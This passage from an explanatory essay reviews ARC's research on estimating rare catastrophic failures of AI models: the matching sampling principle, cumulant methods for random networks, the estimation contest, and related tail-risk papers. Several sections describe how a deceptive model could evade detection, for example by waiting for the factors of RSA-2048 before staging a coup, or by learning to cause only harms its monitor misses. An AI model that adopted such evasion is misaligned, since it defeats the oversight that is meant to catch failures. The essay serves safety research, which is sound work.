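The process that adjusts D is a second source of error. Because it maximizes the estimate, it will tend to find distributions where the estimate is too high, and the model will then train against imaginary failures. ARC's matching sampling principle, its 2025 conjecture about how accurate such estimates can be, doesn't rule this out, because the principle excludes adversarially selected questions. Christiano's 2026 comment allows extra advice for very specific questions, which might help, but something would have to find that advice for each new distribution.

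### Waiting for the factors of RSA-2048

Matolcsi's last worry was that a deceptive model could wait for a signal that no constructed distribution makes likely. He used an old example of Christiano's, in which an AI behaves nicely until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, and then stages a coup. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company published as a factoring challenge. Proposed factors can be checked by multiplying them, but finding them was far beyond anyone's computing power when Matolcsi wrote. He expected humanity to find them eventually, at which point the AI would recognize them and stage the coup.

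A red team that doesn't know the factors can only guess. Each factor is 1,024 bits long. There are 2¹⁰²³ numbers of that length and two of them are correct, so a random guess succeeds with probability 2/2¹⁰²³ = 2⁻¹⁰²², or about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. Guessing only prime numbers would improve the odds by a factor of about 700, which makes no practical difference.

Even a perfect estimator would therefore assign almost no risk to this behavior. If the model's other failures had a total probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, removing the plan for a coup would lower the estimate by less than one part in 10²⁶⁷. Training on the logarithm of the estimate wouldn't help, because the proportional change is just as small. But the true probability of a coup could be close to 1 if someone was likely to factor the number while the AI was still in use. Hilton had counted this problem of small estimates getting "lost in the noise"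 among the most serious objections, though he said Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve it.

ARC had already acknowledged in 2024 that its ideas for constructing distributions would not catch every deceptive model. Its examples included a model that waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle and one that predicts the future from "arcane sociological principles". ARC hoped to handle these cases by understanding the input distribution as well as the AI does, but said that this is closely related to eliciting latent knowledge.

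In 2025 ARC suggested requiring instead that D be able to represent distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from. For example, D could consist of pairs of whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048. That description is short, although nobody may be able to produce such a pair. Every input from D would contain the correct factors, so the probability of a coup would be close to 1 and the training signal would be strong. Computing the estimate wouldn't require the factors, only the fact that they would pass the model's check.

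This is the most promising reply to the RSA example, but it specifies what D must allow without giving a method for finding such a D. The attacker would have to discover the right condition by studying the model, and might instead choose a condition that no input can meet. Matolcsi's statement that nobody had proposed a solution still seems mostly right. The example is a much weaker objection to the modest goal he endorsed, because a training method could remove many rare failures even if it couldn't defeat a trigger designed to be impossible to guess.

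### When the model can fool the detector

Even if every estimate was accurate, a model smarter than its catastrophe detector could produce a catastrophic output that looks harmless. ARC itself lists this as a gap in the scheme. Its default plan was to build the detector from a weaker, trusted model and give it every advantage. The weaker model could think for longer, question the stronger model about each part of a proposal, run experiments and flag anything it didn't understand.

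A detector like this doesn't need to catch most catastrophes. If it catches one in a million, the estimate will be a million times too low, but it may still be far higher for a deceptive model than for a benign one. The comparison fails if the detector has no chance of catching certain catastrophes and the model can identify them. It also fails if false alarms are more common than a deceptive model's mistakes. Training makes the first problem worse, because a model can lower the estimate by learning to cause only the kinds of harm that the detector misses.

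ARC planned to close this gap with mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to distinguish outputs that are harmless from outputs that only look harmless because the model is fooling the detector. ARC's 2025 sketch starts with a detector C that is robust enough that a model could fool it only on purpose. An algorithm would then find an explanation of why C normally returns 0 on the training data. A second detector, A, would return 1 whenever C returned 0 for an unusual reason. Training would minimize the average of max{C(M(x)), A(x)}, so fooling C would also count as a failure. Meanwhile, the attacker would adjust D to maximize the same average.

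Matolcsi observed that relying entirely on anomaly detection would avoid the RSA problem, because the detector could examine the real input when it arrived instead of having to predict it. ARC's combined training scheme doesn't get this benefit automatically, because it still averages over D. To catch the coup, the anomaly detector would have to run while the model was in use, and someone would need a safe way to respond to an alarm. ARC noted in 2024 that blocking an output can itself be catastrophic in a high-stakes situation with no safe alternative.

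Matolcsi had more hope for anomaly detection than for low probability estimation. He didn't expect it to solve alignment in the worst case, but thought it might produce techniques useful alongside other safety methods. By 2026 ARC had mostly given it low priority. Winer wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he couldn't "even begin to articulate" how it would work. He didn't think anyone else at ARC could explain it either, although many colleagues were still optimistic. Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan, but ARC's 2024 and 2025 accounts both depend on it to deal with a model that can fool its detector.

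## What has been built since the critique, and does it reach rare failures?

Every use of the estimates described so far depends on an estimator that ARC did not have in 2025. ARC has since spent most of its effort building one, starting with problems far simpler than language models. Its methods now match or beat random sampling on several of these problems, in one case on rare events. But they only work well on problems whose parameters are random, and the parameters of language models are not.

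### The matching sampling principle

When random sampling estimates a model's average output from N runs, the expected squared error is the variance of a single output divided by N. In 2025 ARC adopted this as the standard to meet, writing the number of runs as 1/ε², so that a smaller ε means a larger budget. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every model architecture M has an estimator G, and every choice of parameters θ has an explanation π not much longer than θ, such that for every ε:

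- G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the model.
- The squared error of G is at most ε² times the variance. In full, 𝔼_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − 𝔼ₓ[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · 𝔼_c[Varₓ(M_θ(c, x))].
- G is mechanistic.

The letter c stands for a context, which is a randomly chosen part of the input. Including it prevents π from simply containing the answer that G has to produce. G's error only has to be small on average over contexts.

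ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose a rough argument puts a model's average output at 0, and G then runs the model on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator must return 100/2ⁿ, because it may count the observed outputs but may not extrapolate from them to the other inputs. It can return 1 only if π explains why the model always outputs 1.

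ARC thinks a method with this handicap can still match sampling, because any pattern too strong to be a coincidence should have a structural reason that π can describe. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49 percent of its inputs, where a rough argument predicts 50 percent. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. If the gap arises because different parts of the circuit reuse the same bits, π can describe the reuse. If the output depends on only ten of the bits, π can list them, and G can check all 1,024 combinations. If G had time for only 512, it would check those and assume an even split for the rest, which is slightly better than sampling.

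The last case shows why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. Some behavior has no explanation, so the only way to estimate it is to check cases. But trained networks contain a lot of structure, and ARC expects a mechanistic method that matches sampling for all parameters to do much better than sampling on these networks. This doesn't follow from the principle, and ARC presents it as a hope. The more immediate benefit was a benchmark. Before 2025, ARC had no particular way to decide whether an estimate was good enough, but now it can compare a method with sampling by proof or by experiment.

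The principle is only that π exists. A more useful version adds that the process ARC hopes to run alongside training can find π in about the time training takes, which would roughly double the compute needed.

### Half-spaces and random products

ARC first applied the standard to a problem in geometry. Each of k random directions in n-dimensional space defines a half-space, the set of points on one side of a plane through the origin. The problem was to find the probability that a random point lies in all k half-spaces. This probability averages 2⁻ᵏ, or about 1 in 1,000 for ten half-spaces, but its exact value depends on the angles between the directions drawn.

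ARC's algorithm adds the half-spaces one at a time, keeping a polynomial that approximates the function "1 if the point is in every half-space so far, 0 otherwise". After adding each half-space, it replaces the result with the best approximation of degree at most d, where d is the largest integer for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². In n = 100 dimensions with a budget of 1/ε² = 10,000 samples, d is 2. At the end, the algorithm calculates the polynomial's average exactly. The hard part was speed, because the obvious way to fit the polynomials takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

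The function in this problem is a product of k random factors, one for each half-space. ARC extended the approach to other products, including the probability that a random input satisfies a random logical formula, and the permanent (a relative of the determinant) of a matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. In 2026 ARC described the results as "relatively general methods", competitive with sampling, for estimating averages of random products. None of these problems involves learned parameters, so none needs an explanation π.

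### Random neural networks

ARC's main result since the critique concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), neural networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a simple function to each neuron. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. (Wilson Wu is not the Gabriel Wu who ran the language model experiment.) The paper's algorithm takes the weights of a particular network and estimates the network's average output without running it on any input.

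The algorithm uses cumulants, which are numbers that summarize a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Those of third order and above measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. Cumulant propagation carries these numbers through the network:

1. Start with the inputs. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0.
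2. Multiply by the layer's weight matrix W. This step is exact: a vector of means μ becomes Wμ, a covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, and the higher cumulants follow a similar rule.
3. Apply the activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The algorithm expands this function as a series of polynomials, calculates the new cumulants from the old ones, and drops nearly all of those above a chosen order K.
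4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then return the mean of the final output.

For example, if a neuron's input is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, its average output after ReLU is 1/√π, or about 0.56.

Dropping the higher cumulants is safe in a wide random network because each neuron adds up many values with random weights. The sum is therefore close to normal, and its higher cumulants shrink as the network gets wider. For a network with n neurons per layer, the mean squared error is on the order of 1/nᴷ. Wilson Wu and colleagues proved that, for small enough ε, their best version needs time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU.

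At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms were often slower than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) attributes this to code that nobody had seriously optimized.

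ARC had already proposed cumulant propagation in 2022, but trying to match sampling led to two important changes to the method. One was to calculate each neuron's variance separately from its covariances with other neurons. Without these changes, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider. This is good evidence that the new standard improved ARC's research, though whether it helps with rare failures is a separate question.

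### An open contest

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning contests, invited outsiders to improve on ARC's estimation methods. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), ARC conceded that its methods break down as networks get deeper. Contestants could use any method, but ARC strongly expected the best possible one to avoid sampling entirely. Under AIcrowd's rules, the score depended on the error in estimating the final layer's average outputs within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations.

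The first full round, on networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, went against ARC's expectation. The best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey, covers only the published entries, and the highest-scoring teams published nothing. It reports that the gain from ARC's own third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to an unstable 1.3 at 32. Two teams ran the network on the same set of 66,048 carefully spaced directions instead of random ones. Analytic estimates still helped as a supplement, and one team reduced the error by a factor of 2.4 by using them at a middle layer to cancel some of the sampling noise.

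For the second round, the organizers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant methods more competitive. Wilson Wu and colleagues had conjectured that the error of a Kth-order cumulant method is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ for L layers of width n. For a third-order method, that bound is 512 times smaller in the second round than in the first. The contestant 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* (2026) that a one-person team was around tenth place in September with a third-order cumulant method. Submissions closed on 17 October and the winners were due in mid-November, but no final results appear to be public as of early December.

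The contest shows that ARC had not matched the best sampling methods even for random networks, once the networks were as deep as those in the first round. This does not refute the principle, which is about the best possible method.

### Networks that have learned something

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would update the estimator's advice after each step of training. ARC expects this to be much harder, because training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that keeps only the low-order ones will miss them.

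ARC's furthest reported progress is on a network with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and only the second is trained. In 2025 ARC proposed treating the value just before the final activation function as a high-degree polynomial of the inputs. The explanation π would store the polynomial's coefficients, which ARC believed it could learn alongside training. The estimator would then sum an infinite series built from these coefficients. ARC could approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for more moderate sizes. It had not announced a full solution by mid-November 2026, when its blog listed no research post newer than Winer's overview.

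ARC has not yet fully explained even some very small trained models. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks to which Matolcsi contributed. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. In August Christiano went further in the comments on *Returning to ARC*, writing that ARC could not yet succeed "even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. ARC has a strict notion of explanation, and Christiano doubted that any other interpretability method could handle these models either. Even so, the largest AlgZoo model is about a billion times smaller than a model with a trillion parameters.

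### Does matching sampling help with rare events?

A short calculation, which is not ARC's, shows that the principle alone guarantees nothing about events too rare to show up in the budgeted runs. If a catastrophe has a true probability of p = 10⁻⁶, the variance of the detector's output is p(1 − p), or about 10⁻⁶. Matolcsi's budget of 10,000 runs gives ε² = 1/10,000, so the principle allows a squared error of about 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰. An estimator that always outputs zero has a squared error of p² = 10⁻¹², 100 times smaller than the limit.

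Answering zero would pass just as easily if the true probability were one in a trillion. It passes whenever the probability p is below about 1/N, where N is the number of runs, and sampling stops being informative in that same range. Assigning the catastrophe an enormous penalty doesn't help, because the permitted error grows by the same factor as the actual error. Increasing N would eventually rule out the answer zero, but only once sampling could be expected to find the catastrophe too.

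Wilson Wu and colleagues at ARC point out that sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1/N, where N is the number of samples, so they tested their algorithm on probabilities that small. They replaced the last activation function with a step function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. The networks had a width of 256 and four hidden layers, and the third-order algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples.

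For probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, which is 100 times lower than 1/N, the typical error was under 30 percent of the true value. The matching standard would have allowed an error of ten times the true value. The algorithm outperformed every alternative tested until the probabilities fell to about 1 in 57 million, nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N. Below that, no method was much better than answering zero. One alternative fitted a normal distribution to sampled values, much like Gaussian Logit Difference in the 2024 experiment. Most of that alternative's error came from ignoring the third-order cumulants.

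This is the best evidence so far that a mechanistic method can reach events that sampling would miss, but the comparison left out importance sampling, which beat ARC's preferred approach in 2024. The rare event was also the smooth tail of a nearly normal distribution in an untrained network. A deceptive model's trigger would be a specific structure created by training, and the algorithm cannot represent it.

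ARC's goals have also moved beyond matching sampling. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano counts estimates as a success only if they can also answer questions that are "intractable for sampling" but should be easy for anyone who understood the model. This closes the gap in the definition of success, but ARC still has to show separately that it can estimate rare failures.

### Rare failures in full language models

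Other researchers have made progress on real language models with less ambitious methods. They usually fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's random choice of words produces a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling, drawing replies from versions of the model that they had made unsafe so that harmful replies were common. On tests of misuse and misalignment, their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

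Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, went further by extrapolating. They blended the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, with those of a copy that no longer tended to refuse harmful requests. As they shifted the blend from the copy to the original, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line, so they measured the rate where compliance was common and extended the line to the original model. For example, if the rate were 1 in 10 at the halfway point and fell tenfold with each further tenth of the way, the original model would comply about once in a million attempts.

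Pernice and Aranguri took prompts that had produced no compliance in 100 attempts and tested whether the method could tell which would produce at least one harmful reply in 100,000. The method did this as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies, and it beat importance sampling. But separating two groups of prompts is easier than estimating each probability accurately. They also warn that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

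*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses methods from statistical physics. Its algorithm repeatedly cuts a completion, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects it by a rule that favors unusual text. It then combines samples drawn at several strengths of this bias and corrects for the bias. The method doesn't need an unsafe copy and can study any measurable property of a whole completion, so it is the closest of the three to Matolcsi's ten-word question. However, the paper only demonstrated it on properties such as reading difficulty, in a tiny model trained on children's stories. Dorman and colleagues expect that applying it to commercial models will take wide collaboration.

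These methods are much closer to practical use than ARC's, and a developer with an unsafe copy of a model could try the first two now. A saving of 10 to 30 times is modest when the failure might happen once in a trillion uses. Holding the prompt fixed also misses failures that depend on an unusual input. The extrapolation assumes that behavior measured along part of the path continues along the rest. ARC wants to avoid this kind of assumption because a deceptive model could violate it.

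### Christiano's return and the odds

Christiano returned to ARC in August 2026, planning to spend the next six months mainly on its research agenda. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete. Those goals include producing estimates that sampling cannot provide and finding explanations automatically and efficiently, even for models trained on real-world data. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Accounting for these odds and some smaller benefits, he expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce that risk by a relative couple of percent, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

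He also thinks that if the bet fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. Matolcsi reported that people at ARC had earlier put the chance of success at 10 to 20 percent. Christiano's estimate is at the bottom of that range even after ARC's results on random networks, though the figures may not refer to the same goals or deadline.
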